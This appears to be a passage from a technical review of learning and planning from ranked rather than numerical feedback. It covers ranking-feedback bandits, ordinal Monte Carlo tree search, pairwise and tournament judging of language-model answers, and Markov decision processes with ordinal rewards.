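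In one example, the first action earns a reward of 1, the second earns 5, and the first then earns 5. The averages are now 3 and 5, so the second action still ranks first. The learner can't tell from this ranking that the gap between the averages has halved from 4 to 2.

A ranking of averages contains information that a duel lacks. In Yu's counterexample, the action that wins nine duels in ten has the lower average reward, so after enough trials the ranking will almost certainly place the other action first. A learner that keeps testing every action will therefore eventually identify the one with the highest average reward, but it is difficult to decide how much testing is enough.

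### Why the regret can't be logarithmic

An ordinary bandit learner can see when two actions have close averages and test the second action more often. A learner that sees only rankings can infer that two actions are close only if they keep swapping places in the ranking, which may never happen. By the separation lemma of Maran and colleagues, if one action has a higher expected reward than another, there is a positive probability that its running average stays at least as high as the other's, however many times the learner tries each.

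The proof uses the midpoint between the two expected rewards. If this midpoint is subtracted from every reward, each action's running total is a random walk. The better action's walk drifts upward and has some chance of never falling below its starting point, while the other's drifts downward and has some chance of never rising above it. Because the walks are independent, both can happen together. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, the other does so with probability 0.4, and both otherwise give 0. The first action's average stays above 0.5 from the first trial on with probability 0.2, and the second's stays below 0.5 with the same probability. The ranking therefore has at least a 4 percent chance of being right from the start and never changing.

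Maran and colleagues use this lemma to rule out logarithmic regret. Suppose action 1 gives a reward half the time, action 2 gives one slightly less often, and action 1 always ranks first. To keep regret logarithmic, the learner can test action 2 only about c ln t times in t rounds, for some constant c. The learner sees the same ranking whether action 2 is slightly or much worse, so c can't depend on the gap.

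Now suppose action 2 actually gives a reward with probability ½ + ε. If ε is small enough compared with 1/c, the few tests of action 2 can easily give poor results and leave it ranked second. The chance of this falls so slowly that the expected regret grows as a power of t instead of logarithmically. An ordinary learner avoids this because it tests action 2 more often when the averages are close.

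### Two algorithms for ranked averages

Dynamical Ranking Exploration-Exploitation, or DREE, explores slightly more often than an algorithm with logarithmic regret could. In round t, it tries any action it has tried fewer than f(t) times, and if there is none, it plays the top-ranked action. The function f must grow faster than ln t. With f(t) = (ln t)², DREE tries every action at least about 190 times in a million rounds.

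For any fixed set of actions, DREE's regret eventually grows no faster than order f(T), which can be very close to logarithmic, but reaching that point can take a long time. The proof requires roughly (2/Δ²) ln t trials of an action that trails the best by Δ. With f(t) = (ln t)², the learner reaches that number only when ln t exceeds 2/Δ², which takes about 3,000 rounds for a gap of 0.5 and e²⁰⁰ rounds for a gap of 0.1. A faster-growing f shortens the wait but leads to more tests of bad actions.

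Ranking Logarithmic Phased Elimination, or R-LPE, uses the whole history of rankings and requires the number of rounds, T, in advance. It repeatedly tries every remaining action once and then records how they rank. At each of about ln T checkpoints, after m trials of each action, it keeps only the actions that have ranked above each other remaining action in at least m²/T of the m recorded rankings. With a million rounds, an action must have ranked above each of the others at least once after 1,000 trials, 100 times after 10,000, and 10,000 times after 100,000.

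This threshold works for both large and small gaps. When two actions differ by Δ, the worse one typically leads in about 1/Δ² rankings before it falls behind for good. It therefore survives until m²/T reaches 1/Δ², which happens at m = √T/Δ. Each trial of the worse action loses Δ, so the total loss is about √T for any gap. The learner may also drop the best action by accident, but Maran and colleagues prove that this is unlikely when the gap is large and adds little loss when it is small.

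For rewards with Gaussian noise, Maran and colleagues show that R-LPE's regret is at most 62n⁴ (ln T)² √T, where n is the number of actions. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the √T growth of regret in ordinary bandits and improves on the T^(2/3) growth for a learner that explores for a fixed time and then commits to the top-ranked action. The constants are large, though. With two actions whose expected rewards differ by at most 1, regret can't exceed T, and the bound drops below T only after about 5 × 10¹¹ rounds. They report that both algorithms had much lower regret than existing methods in simulations, so the bound probably overstates the actual regret by a wide margin.

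### Why no algorithm is best in both senses

Two common ways to judge how regret grows are to fix the actions and let T increase, as in the result for DREE, and to consider the worst possible actions at each T, as in the result for R-LPE. Standard algorithms for numerical rewards, such as UCB, do well by both measures, with regret of order ln T for fixed actions and about √T in the worst case.

With ranked averages, a learner has to trade off low regret for fixed actions against low regret in the worst case. Maran and colleagues prove that if the first regret grows like T^α and the second like T^β, then 2α + β must be at least 1. If α is close to 0, as for DREE, β must be close to 1, so in the worst case the learner loses almost a constant amount per round. If β is one half, as for R-LPE up to logarithmic factors, α must be at least one quarter.

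The reason is again how often the learner tests the second-ranked action. A learner that rarely tests it incurs less regret when that action really is worse. But if the action is slightly better and lost early comparisons by chance, the learner takes very long to correct the ranking. Testing it more often corrects such errors sooner, but adds regret when the ranking was right all along.

### When the rewards keep changing

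Maran and colleagues also prove that if an adversary can choose the rewards, no algorithm that sees only ranked averages can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when learning fails in this way and what makes it possible again. Regret is the shortfall in total utility compared with the best single action in hindsight, so the objective is still numerical.

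People can rank the actions by their utility in the current round, as one-time customers do, or by their average utility so far, as returning customers might. In both cases, they rank either all the actions or only those that the learner proposes.

Rankings are noisy and follow the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. For two actions with utilities u and v, the first ranks higher with probability

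1 / (1 + e^(−(u − v)/τ)),

where τ is called the temperature. If the first action is better by 0.1, it ranks higher about 52 percent of the time at τ = 1, 73 percent at τ = 0.1, and almost always at τ = 0.01.

Their first negative result concerns rankings by current utility at temperatures of 0.1 or less. In the proof, action b always has utility 0, and action a's utility varies at random between two values:

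| | Low value of a | High value of a | Average utility of a | How often a ranks first at τ = 0.1 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | −0.5 (31%) | 0.15 (69%) | −0.05 | 56.8% | b |
| Case 2 | −0.02 (58%) | 0.1 (42%) | 0.03 | 56.8% | a |

The two cases produce identical rankings, so the learner behaves the same way in both. Choosing a loses 0.05 per round on average in the first case, and choosing b loses 0.03 in the second. The mixture with the smallest worst-case loss picks a about 37.5 percent of the time, and it loses almost 0.02 per round in either case, or about 19,000 over a million rounds. Although Liu and colleagues allow for an adversary, the proof needs only ordinary random variation. As in Yu's counterexample, the learner cannot tell from the comparisons how bad the occasional bad results are.

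A method is consistent if it finds the right answer given enough data. How people choose determines whether comparisons allow consistent learning of a numerical objective. Under the linear rule of Ailon and colleagues, an action's average win rate would depend only on the average gap in utility. Action a would win 47.5 percent of the time in the first case and about 51.5 percent in the second, so the learner could tell the two cases apart. The Plackett–Luce curve is not a straight line, so a large loss lowers the win rate by less than it lowers the average utility.

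### How temperature and steady utilities help

Liu and colleagues' method can recover utilities from rankings by current utility if the utilities change slowly. It measures how often each action comes ahead of a fixed reference action in the most recent rankings. If that share is x, the estimated gap in utility between the two actions is τ ln(x/(1 − x)). At τ = 0.1, a share of 73 percent gives a gap of about 0.1. The learner then passes the estimates to any standard algorithm for numerical utilities.

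The method requires the value of τ. Except where the method limits extreme estimates, a wrong value would multiply all the gaps by the same factor and leave the order of the actions unchanged. A wrong assumption about the shape of the curve could be more harmful.

Some noise in the rankings is useful, because how often the worse action ranks first shows how close the two actions are. At a very low temperature, the better action always ranks first, so the rankings don't show the size of the gap, while at a very high temperature the rankings are almost random. Liu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error contains the factor τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)², which is about 14 at τ = 1 and 44 at τ = 10, but about 49 million at τ = 0.1.

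The condition for learning is that the utilities' total change over T rounds grows more slowly than T. The learner can then use recent rankings as evidence about current utilities. For example, if the total change is of order √T, the extra regret from using rankings grows only slightly more slowly than T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is of order T^(5/6) when people rank every action and T^(9/10) when they rank only proposed ones.

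An action's average utility changes slowly even when its current utility changes quickly, because a single round has little effect on a long history. If the learner sees rankings of all actions by average utility and the temperature is constant, it therefore needs no limit on how much utilities change, and its regret can be as low as about T^(5/6).

At low temperatures, the same long memory can hide a change in which action is better. Liu and colleagues construct a case with four phases of T rounds each. Action a gives a reward of 0.1 in the first phase and 0 in the second, while b gives 0 and then 0.2. In the last two phases, either b gives 1 and a gives 0 (the first scenario), or a gives 0.4 and b gives 0.2 (the second scenario). To do well in the first scenario, the learner must almost stop trying a. In the second, those few tries raise a's average only to about 0.13, while b's is at least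 0.16. The learner therefore sees b ranked above a in both scenarios, even though a has become the better choice in the second.

The table summarizes their results. The third column gives temperatures at which some sequences of utilities make regret grow in proportion to T, at least up to logarithmic factors. The last column gives what a learner needs to avoid this at a constant temperature.

| Ranking based on | Actions ranked | Temperatures at which learning can fail | Limit on total change in utilities |
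|---|---|---|---|
| Current utility | all or proposed | 0.1 or less | slower than T |
| Average utility | all | at most of order 1/(T ln T) | none |
| Average utility | proposed only | at most of order 1/ln T | slower than T^(1/3) |

Liu and colleagues leave open whether the limit in the last row is necessary.

### From low regret to equilibrium

The limit on change is easier to meet in a game where every player uses a slowly adapting algorithm. For example, a ride-sharing platform might suggest drivers to riders and riders to drivers, and receive only rankings as feedback. How good a suggestion is for one side depends on what the platform suggests to the other.

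Liu and colleagues aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a possibly random joint plan under which no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. A player's regret is what they could have gained from such a commitment. So if no player's regret exceeds 0.01 per round, no player could gain more than 0.01 on average by committing to a fixed action instead of following the average of the players' past joint strategies.

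Each player's utilities change only when the other players change their strategies. If every algorithm moves its strategy by a small enough step each round, everyone's utilities change slowly and the platform can estimate them from rankings. Smaller steps make the estimates more accurate but also make the players adapt more slowly, so the step size has to shrink at the right rate as T grows.

Rankings by average utility may lead to an equilibrium even at temperatures near zero. If people rank all the actions, the top one is the best response to the other players' past behavior. Always playing that response is an old procedure called fictitious play. It reaches an equilibrium in some games, although it can have high regret against an arbitrary opponent.

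### Choosing a language model for each request

Liu and colleagues tested their method on language-model routing, where a service decides which of several models should answer a user's request. They used four models: Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. In each round, the simulation drew a prompt from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations and human preferences, and a reward model scored the models' responses. The learner proposed several models and received only a noisy ranking of them, based on their average scores so far. Its average regret fell over time at different temperatures and with different numbers of proposed models, so its performance approached that of always using the best single model.

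Liu and colleagues motivate the task with a user who moves from creative writing to coding, but this simulation did not include such a shift. The prompts all came from the same dataset, so the model that was best on average stayed the same. The scores did jump from prompt to prompt, which violates the assumptions of the theorem for this setting. The rankings came from a reward model and the Plackett–Luce formula rather than from users.

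In further simulations with ten actions and ten million rounds, Liu and colleagues controlled how fast the utilities changed. When the learner received rankings of its proposed actions by average utility, regret grew more slowly than T with total change of order T^0.5 or T^0.7, even though the proof allows only T^(1/3). The researchers repeated each setting ten times and reported the best of several parameter choices. The temperatures were 0.5, 1 and 2, well above the levels at which learning becomes impossible. The learner estimated utilities from the latest 50,000 to 150,000 rankings, far more than a single user of a routing service would provide.

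## Searching a tree of future actions with ranked outcomes

A bandit learner faces the same options in every round, whereas a move in a game changes which moves come next. Monte Carlo tree search plays out many continuations in a simulator and records them in a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move it has tried. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the root, follow the most promising moves down the tree until reaching a position with an untried move.
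2. Expansion: make that move and add the resulting position to the tree.
3. Simulation: play a rollout from there with random moves until the game ends or the rollout reaches a length limit. If the game isn't over, use a rough estimate of the position's value, such as the current score.
4. Backpropagation: pass the result back up the path and update the record of every move on it.

In the selection step, "most promising" means the highest value of a formula called UCT, which applies the upper confidence bound method at each position:

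X̄(a) + 2C √(2 ln n / n(a)).

X̄(a) is the average reward of the rollouts that passed through move a, n is the number of visits to the position, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried a there, and C controls exploration. Suppose 80 of 100 rollouts in a platform game began with a jump and averaged 0.60, while 20 began by standing still and averaged 0.55. With C set to 1/√2, a common choice, the exploration bonus is 0.48 for jumping and 0.96 for standing still, so the next rollout begins by standing still. Because the bonuses depend only on counts, the average is the only part of the formula that needs numerical rewards, and an ordinal search has to replace it.

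### Comparing pairs of rollouts

*Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2018) replaces the average with comparisons between pairs of moves. At each position, the program selects two moves, simulates both, and records which one led to the better outcome. It chooses the pair with relative UCB, a dueling bandit algorithm that looks for a Condorcet winner. The first move is one that, given the data so far, could still win at least half its comparisons with every other move. The second is the move with the best chance of beating the first.

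Preference-based search selects two moves at every position, so the search grows exponentially with depth. Joppen and Fürnkranz calculate that where ordinary search follows a path of n positions, the preference-based search covers 2ⁿ − 1 positions and runs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rollouts. When ordinary search covers ten positions with one rollout, preference-based search covers 1,023 positions with 512 rollouts. A first estimate of ten moves also takes 45 comparisons, one for each pair, while ordinary search needs ten rollouts. The search grows more slowly when the program selects the same move twice at a position, as it can once it has found a move that is clearly best.

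The program passes only the better of the two outcomes up to the position above, because passing up both would give the root too many comparisons from the latest round. This can make a position look better than it is. If both available moves lead to a good outcome half the time, the better of two rollouts is good 75 percent of the time. The overestimate disappears when the program settles on one move.

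Joppen and colleagues tested the method on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid until they are in order. They compared it with ordinary search. Both searches used the same estimate of how many moves remained, but the preference-based search used it only to tell which of two positions was closer to the goal. With up to about 1,000 simulated moves per decision, both failed to solve most puzzles, and ordinary search did somewhat better. With more simulated moves and the best settings, the preference-based search usually solved slightly more puzzles than ordinary search. Its results also depended less on the choice of settings, though with poor settings it improved more slowly than ordinary search as the number of simulated moves grew.

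### A Borda score in place of the average

Joppen and Fürnkranz next proposed an ordinal search, O-MCTS, which goes back to one rollout per round. For each position, the program stores how often each move has led to each outcome. It can then compare a new outcome with the other moves' earlier outcomes, just as the clinic could compare treatments without treating patients in pairs. From these counts it estimates each move's Borda score, B(a), and uses it in place of X̄(a) in the formula. This applies the O-UCB rule at every position, so the rule's disputed regret guarantee doesn't establish how well the search works.

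Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) give an example of two moves with three rollouts each. Move a returned 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and move b returned 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The averages are 0.4 for a and 0.3 for b. Of the nine ways to pair a result of a with a result of b, a wins the three that involve its 1 and loses the other six, so the Borda scores are 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b. Both moves have the same exploration bonus because the search has tried them equally often. Ordinary search, which uses the averages, therefore tries a next, while O-MCTS, which uses the Borda scores, tries b.

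Action a has the higher average only because its best result counts as 1. If that result had any value between 0.35 and 0.7, the order of the six results would be the same, but b would have the higher average. O-MCTS picks b in both cases, and would do so even if a's best result were worth a thousand times as much as any other result in the game.

Joppen and Fürnkranz also give an example like the jump in the platform game, in which a risky move turns out better than a safe one 70 percent of the time but has a lower average. O-MCTS chooses the risky move and accepts a rare disaster, but they acknowledge that the example can be inverted so that ordinary search makes the right choice. O-MCTS doesn't always take more risk than ordinary search, since it turns down a rare large gain in the previous example.

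A Borda score also rates a move only relative to the alternatives at the same position. A move that scores 0.8 among terrible moves may be worse than one that scores 0.4 among excellent moves, so scores from different positions are not comparable. This is a problem for plans with several stages.

### The video-game test of 2021

Joppen and Fürnkranz compared five programs on seven video games. They ranked the programs by share of games won and broke ties by average score. The table gives each program's average rank, where 1 is the best possible.

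| Program | How it judges a move | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| O-MCTS | Borda score | 1.6 |
| Ordinary search | average reward | 2.5 |
| YOLOBOT | specialized methods; a winner of several competitions | 2.6 |
| Preference-based search | duels between rollouts | 3.5 |
| MIXMAX | one quarter highest reward, three quarters average reward | 4.7 |

Joppen and Fürnkranz tested each game with four budgets, from 250 to 10,000 calls to the simulator, for a total of 28 problems. On each problem, they tried the four tree searches with 36 combinations of rollout length and exploration setting. They played 40 games with each combination and reported the results of the best combination. The lead of O-MCTS over ordinary and preference-based search was statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

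This lead comes mostly from higher scores rather than more wins. O-MCTS won a larger share of games than ordinary search on seven of the 28 problems and a smaller share on six. On the other 15, the two methods won equally often, and O-MCTS always had the higher average score. In *Whackamole*, where the player collects mushrooms and avoids a cat, both won every game at the largest budget, but O-MCTS averaged 72.5 points and ordinary search 44.4. The clearest gain in wins was in *Chase*, a game about catching animals, where O-MCTS won more often at all four budgets.

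How the rewards were coded may explain part of the difference in scores. Joppen and Fürnkranz scored games from 0 to 1, with losses in the lowest third, unfinished games in the middle third and wins in the top third. A few extra points in an unfinished game therefore hardly change the average, while a ranking counts the smallest lead as much as the largest. They note that another coding could have improved ordinary search. In the 2019 version of the test, they rescaled the rewards separately at each position, which made little difference, but they did not test other ways of weighing points against wins.

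Reporting the best of 36 settings makes all four tree searches look stronger than they are. If every setting had a true win rate of one half, the best of the 36 would still win about two thirds of its 40 games by chance. The searches benefit alike, but YOLOBOT had no settings to tune and played only 40 games per problem, so the test understates its relative strength. YOLOBOT's designers also built it for a limit of 20 milliseconds per move, and larger budgets may have made it play worse. Tuning doesn't explain O-MCTS's lead over ordinary search, however. In a ranking of all settings across all problems, every version of O-MCTS with some exploration and rollouts of at most five moves ranked above the best version of ordinary search.

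Joppen and Fürnkranz chose the games by playing every game in a public collection and keeping those that were varied, not too complex and, in their view, solvable by the programs, so the results may not carry over to the games they left out. They also limited calls to the simulator instead of time, so O-MCTS was not penalized for its slower bookkeeping. A new outcome changes the Borda scores of all the moves at a position, and updating them took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average. The whole search slowed down by much less because most of the time was spent simulating the game.

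### Outcome scales with many values

Updating Borda scores takes more computation as the number of distinct outcomes grows. A scale of five labels requires little, but if rewards contain random noise, almost every rollout produces a new value, and the search has to store and compare all of these values at each position. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* deals with this by grouping neighboring outcomes into buckets and treating all outcomes in a bucket as equal.

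The program tries to keep the buckets equally full, because without distances it can't make them equally wide. It starts with a single bucket and allows up to k ln t buckets after t outcomes. Each time the limit allows another bucket, the program splits the fullest one at the median of the last three outcomes to arrive there. The borders between buckets then approximate quantiles. With k set at 2, a position needs only 13 buckets after 1,000 outcomes and 23 after 100,000. The scale is therefore finer at positions that the search visits often than at those it has almost abandoned.

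The paper tested the method on three of the video games, with and without random noise in the rewards. Bucketing made no significant difference to wins, scores or speed, probably because the searches ran too few rollouts for the savings to matter. Ordinal search handled noise better than ordinary search. At the highest noise level, ordinary search won almost no games, while ordinal search still won roughly 60 to 90 percent of its games of *Jaws*, in which a submarine escapes a shark. Large noise can make average rewards vary by much more than the exploration bonus, whereas Borda scores always stay between 0 and 1. In *Whackamole*, ordinal search even won more games with noise, because the noise hid the small rewards that had led the player close to the cat.

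### Pairwise judging inside a language-model search

Later systems use the same ideas to search for answers to mathematical problems. In *LLaMA-Berry*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a tree in which each position is a complete solution. To make a move, the language model Llama-3.1-8B criticizes a solution and writes a better one. They argue that numerical scores are volatile because grading standards differ from problem to problem. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls their evaluation method an innovation. Other systems it covers, such as AlphaLLM, learn numerical values instead.

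LLaMA-Berry values a solution in four steps:

1. A smaller model, trained on 7.8 million pairs of solutions, judges which of two solutions is better. It does this for all pairs found so far.
2. If one solution beats a second and the second beats a third, the program counts the first as beating the third as well.
3. The program ranks the solutions by how many others they beat and breaks ties by the judge's confidence.
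4. The ranking becomes a score with equal steps. Five solutions get 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, however close or far apart they are in quality.

This score makes up 90 percent of the solution's value in the tree, and the rest comes from its win rate against neighboring solutions. This value replaces the average reward in UCT. When the search adds a new solution, its parent's value moves a tenth of the way toward the new solution's value. The program therefore averages places in a ranking as if each step between places counted equally.

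Zhang and colleagues call the third step an enhanced Borda count, but it is closer to a Copeland score because it counts the opponents a solution beats, not the size of the wins. The second step makes this score sensitive to a single error. Suppose the judge orders 16 solutions correctly except that it prefers the worst to the best. The second step then counts the worst as beating everything the best beats, so every solution beats every other and all 16 tie. Without that step, counting wins would have left the best solution tied for first and the worst tied for last. The judge's confidence can break some of these ties, but in a cycle of three it may only repeat the cycle.

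With 16 rollouts, LLaMA-Berry solved 96.1 percent of a set of school math problems and 8 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. When the main model rated its own solutions instead, the search solved 81.4 percent and 2 of 30. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, since switching to ranking also replaced an untrained judge with one trained on millions of examples.

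The scores also depend on how the system picks its final answer. On 500 competition problems, the older Llama-3-8B scored 63.8 percent when the reward model chose among the 16 attempts and 39.6 percent when a majority vote did. On a multiple-choice science test, Zhang and colleagues report 92.4 percent for a system whose base model scored 30.4 percent and whose judge learned only from mathematics. Sixteen attempts at a question with four options will usually include the right answer, and the paper's definition of a solved problem could be read as requiring only one correct attempt. If that is how they counted, the figures show how often the search found a correct answer, not how often the ranking could identify it.

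### Tournaments between finished answers

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 drop the tree and use comparisons only to choose among finished answers. A model writes several answers to a question, and a judge picks one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses two common formats for the judge, which either rates one answer at a time from 0 to 100 or sees two and replies with A, B or a tie. Because the answers already exist, the choice is among certain outcomes and a correct ranking is enough to pick the best one, but the judge may get the ranking wrong.

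A knockout tournament among eight answers takes seven matches, while comparing every pair takes 28. If the better answer always wins its match, a Condorcet winner wins the tournament, as Risky would among the three treatments. If the answers form a cycle, the winner depends on how the matches are arranged. With the three dice, if each match goes to the die that wins more often, the die that sits out the first round wins the final.

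*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) reviews earlier work, including PairJudge, a 2025 system that trains a judge on 432,000 comparisons and runs knockout tournaments between mathematical solutions. Another team combined pairwise judgments using either knockouts or Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Yanxi Chen and colleagues proved that the chance of a wrong final answer can be made arbitrarily small if the model sometimes answers correctly and the judge is right more often than chance. Generating more answers makes it likelier that one is correct, and repeating each judgment makes it likelier that a correct answer wins its matches. Repetition doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

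Guan and Du try to avoid such repeated mistakes by having five judges compare the two answers on different aspects, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. Each judge compares the pair twice, once in each order, because language models tend to favor an answer for its position in the prompt. If a judge's two verdicts disagree, the program assigns its vote at random. The answer with more votes advances to the next round.

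The table shows results for eight answers by GPT-5.2. In the last three rows, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judges the answers. HMMT is a university-run mathematics tournament, and HLE is a set of very hard academic questions. The first four result columns give the percentage correct, and the last gives a chess engine's rating of the chosen move's strength, in pawns.

| How the system picks an answer | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Valid chess move | Best chess move |
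|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 | 1.866 |
| Highest reward-model score | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 | 1.666 |
| Tournament, five general judgments | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 | 1.519 |
| Most approvals on five aspects | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 | 1.856 |
| Tournament, five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 | 1.982 |

Guan and Du conclude that comparing answers and separating aspects both help. They don't say which matters more, but their results suggest that separating aspects does. Judges that approved or rejected one answer at a time on five aspects did better on all five tasks than a tournament in which judges were asked only which answer was better. With answers from a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, this held for four of the five tasks. Asking the general question five times instead of once raised the AIME score only from 66.7 to 69.3, as one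 would expect if the judge repeats its mistakes.

Comparisons improved results when the aspects stayed the same, but they used more computation. For eight answers, the tournament makes 70 calls to a judge and the approval method makes 40. Each call in the tournament also contains two answers, so the judges read up to about four times as much text. An approval method that used the same amount of computation might reduce the difference in results. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) adds that tests of scoring against comparing often also change the prompt format and the order of the candidates, either of which can affect the result.

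A knockout could eliminate the best answer early, but redrawing the bracket had little effect on Guan and Du's results. When one of two answers was correct, the judges' majority preferred it in 78 to 92 percent of matches, depending on the model and task. If the matches were independent, a single correct answer among eight would win all three of its rounds only 48 to 79 percent of the time. But most problems had several correct answers, so losing one often didn't matter. Individual judges' preferences were free of cycles in 89 to 98 percent of triples. Random choices would avoid cycles in 75 percent of triples, so the low end of that range is weaker evidence of consistency than it may seem.

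Users can also add their own aspect and give it extra votes. If conciseness gets three votes, it can outweigh two other aspects that both favor a longer answer. Users can therefore use votes to set a trade-off between qualities, as the designer of a numerical reward does with numbers. Raising the weight of conciseness from zero to three votes shortened the chosen AIME solutions by 13 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16 percent for GPT-5.2. No weight reduced the number of correct answers by more than three on either mathematics test.

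## Planning many decisions in sequence

Many tasks produce an outcome at every step. A patient on a long treatment, for example, has good, middling and bad weeks. With numerical rewards, an agent can add up the rewards from each step and compare the totals. It can't add up ranks. If it knows only that a good week is better than a middling one and a middling week is better than a bad one, it can't work out whether two good weeks and a bad one are better than three middling ones.

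*Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) gives an example with two states and three rewards: big, small and nothing. In state 1, the agent can take the small reward and stay there, or take the big one and have a 50 percent chance of moving to state 2. In state 2, it gets nothing and returns to state 1. Rewards at each step count half as much as those at the step before. Call the policy of always taking the big reward Grab, and that of always taking the small one Stay. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, Grab earns 3.2 in total and Stay earns 2. If they are 10, 9 and 0, Grab earns 16 and Stay earns 18. If getting nothing is worth 0, Grab is better only when the big reward is worth more than 1.25 times the small one, and their ranking alone doesn't determine whether it is.

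### Counting the outcomes of each rank

In the ordinal-reward decision process that Weng proposes, each step yields a rank, and the agent counts how often each rank occurs, with later steps counting for less. Starting from state 1, the two policies have these average counts:

| Policy | Big | Small | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Stay | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both rows add up to 2, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so we can read them as shares. Grab's outcomes are 80 percent big rewards and 20 percent nothing, while Stay's are all small rewards.

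Apart from discounting, these counts ignore the order in which outcomes occur. They are also averages over many runs, so a treatment that gives every patient one bad week in ten has the same counts as one that gives a tenth of the patients only bad weeks. The discount factor is also a number that somebody has to choose. Ordinary planning with expected sums of rewards has the same limitations.

Sometimes the counts alone are enough to reject a policy. For each rank, Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, adds up the counts at that rank and above. If one policy's sum is at least as high as another's at every rank, it earns at least as much under any rewards that respect the order. This test is stochastic dominance applied to a whole path. It doesn't decide between Grab and Stay, because Grab yields more big rewards but Stay more often yields at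 least a small one.

### Where the numbers come back in

One way to compare the counts is to prefer the policy with the most outcomes of the top rank, and look at the next rank only to break ties. Weng objects that a single top outcome would outweigh a hundred outcomes of the second rank. He proposes three conditions instead. The agent must be able to put all possible counts in a consistent order. Adding the same outcome to two counts must not change which is better. Any advantage, if repeated often enough, must make up for any fixed disadvantage. Weng proves that an agent meets these conditions exactly when it compares counts as if it gave each rank a number and added up the numbers for all the outcomes. An agent that accepts the conditions therefore needs numerical rewards.

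In *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, Weng gives each rank a numerical value based on a reference point, which is a collection of outcomes that the agent tries to beat. The value is the share of those outcomes at that rank or below it. Any standard planning method can then find the policy with the highest total value. That policy maximizes the chance that an outcome drawn from its path is at least as good as one drawn from the reference.

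The reference can be a path that people consider acceptable, such as a robot's route with few dangerous zones, or an existing policy, such as that of a good human player in a strategy game. If the reference is a single rank, the agent only tries to reach that rank as often as possible. The rewards are evenly spaced if all ranks are equally common in the reference.

The choice of reference can decide which policy is best. With Stay as the reference, big and small rewards are both worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, so Stay scores 1 and Grab scores 0.8. With Grab as the reference, a big reward is worth 1, while a small reward and nothing are each worth 0.2, so Grab scores 0.84 and Stay scores 0.2. Each policy is best when it is the reference, partly because the formula counts a tie as a full win, which favors the reference policy. If a tie counts as half a win, Grab is better with either reference,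 by 0.8 to 0.5 with Stay as the reference and by 0.5 to 0.2 with Grab. Weng acknowledges that the method replaces the difficulty of choosing rewards with the difficulty of choosing a reference point, but he considers a reference easier to justify and interpret.

A quantile requires no numerical rewards. However much the big reward is worth, Grab has the better median, because most of its outcomes are big rewards, and Stay has the better 0.1-quantile, because a fifth of Grab's outcomes are nothing. To find the best policy by a quantile q, Weng uses linear programs whose unknowns are the discounted numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. The first program minimizes the share of outcomes at the lowest rank. If that share is below q, the agent can achieve a better quantile than the lowest rank, so the next program minimizes the share at the lowest two ranks, and so on. The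 best achievable quantile is the first rank for which no policy can keep the share of outcomes at or below it under q. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) also gives an algorithm for finding the best policy by a quantile and tests it on random decision processes and on the control of a data center.

### A plan that reverses

Comparing whole plans by win probability or by a quantile creates a difficulty that comparing them by expected utility doesn't. Suppose the possible outcomes, from worst to best, are Bad, Good, Fine and Great. With probability 0.4, the agent gets Good and has nothing to decide. Otherwise it chooses between X, which gives Great with probability 0.6 and Bad with probability 0.4, and Y, which always gives Fine.

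An agent that reaches the choice has reason to pick X, because X beats Y with probability 0.6 and X's median outcome is Great, while Y's is Fine.

Now suppose the agent has to plan before it knows whether it will reach the choice. The plan to choose X gives Bad with probability 0.24, Good with probability 0.4 and Great with probability 0.36, so its median is Good. The plan to choose Y gives Good with probability 0.4 and Fine with probability 0.6, so its median is Fine. The plan to choose Y now has the better median.

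It also wins more often if we compare independent runs of the two plans. The table lists the possible pairings, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Run of the plan with X | Run of the plan with Y | Probability of this pairing | Chance that the plan with Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| gets Good | gets Good | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| gets Good | reaches the choice | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| reaches the choice | gets Good | 0.24 | 0.4 |
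| reaches the choice | reaches the choice | 0.36 | 0.4 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 0.56. The plan with Y leads because of the second row, where Fine always beats Good, whereas X would beat Good only 60 percent of the time. If we vary the probability of getting Good at the start, the plan with Y wins more than half of the comparisons whenever that probability is above 0.2.

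The result changes if both plans face the same chance event. With probability 0.4, both plans give Good and tie. With probability 0.6, both reach the choice, where X wins 60 percent of the time. The plan with X therefore wins with probability 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.56, and the agent has no reason to change its mind at the choice.

The right comparison depends on the situation. If two players each have their own luck, their results should be compared as independent runs. A doctor who wonders how the same patient would do under two plans should compare the plans under the same chance event. A shared event that comes before the plans diverge only adds ties, so it can't reverse a preference. But comparing actions under the same events can still produce cycles, and once two plans lead to different states, it may be unclear which later events they share.

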